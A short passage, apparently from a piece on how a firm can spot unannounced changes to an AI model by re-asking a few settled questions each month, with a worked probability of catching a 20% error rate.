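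Developers don't always announce changes, so someone could also ask ten of the settled questions on the first of each month. If the error rate on such questions had risen to 20%, there would be an 89% chance of at least one wrong answer. One error wouldn't prove that the model had changed, but it would be a good reason to ask the other 50. If the new version does better than the old one, the firm should spend less time checking.
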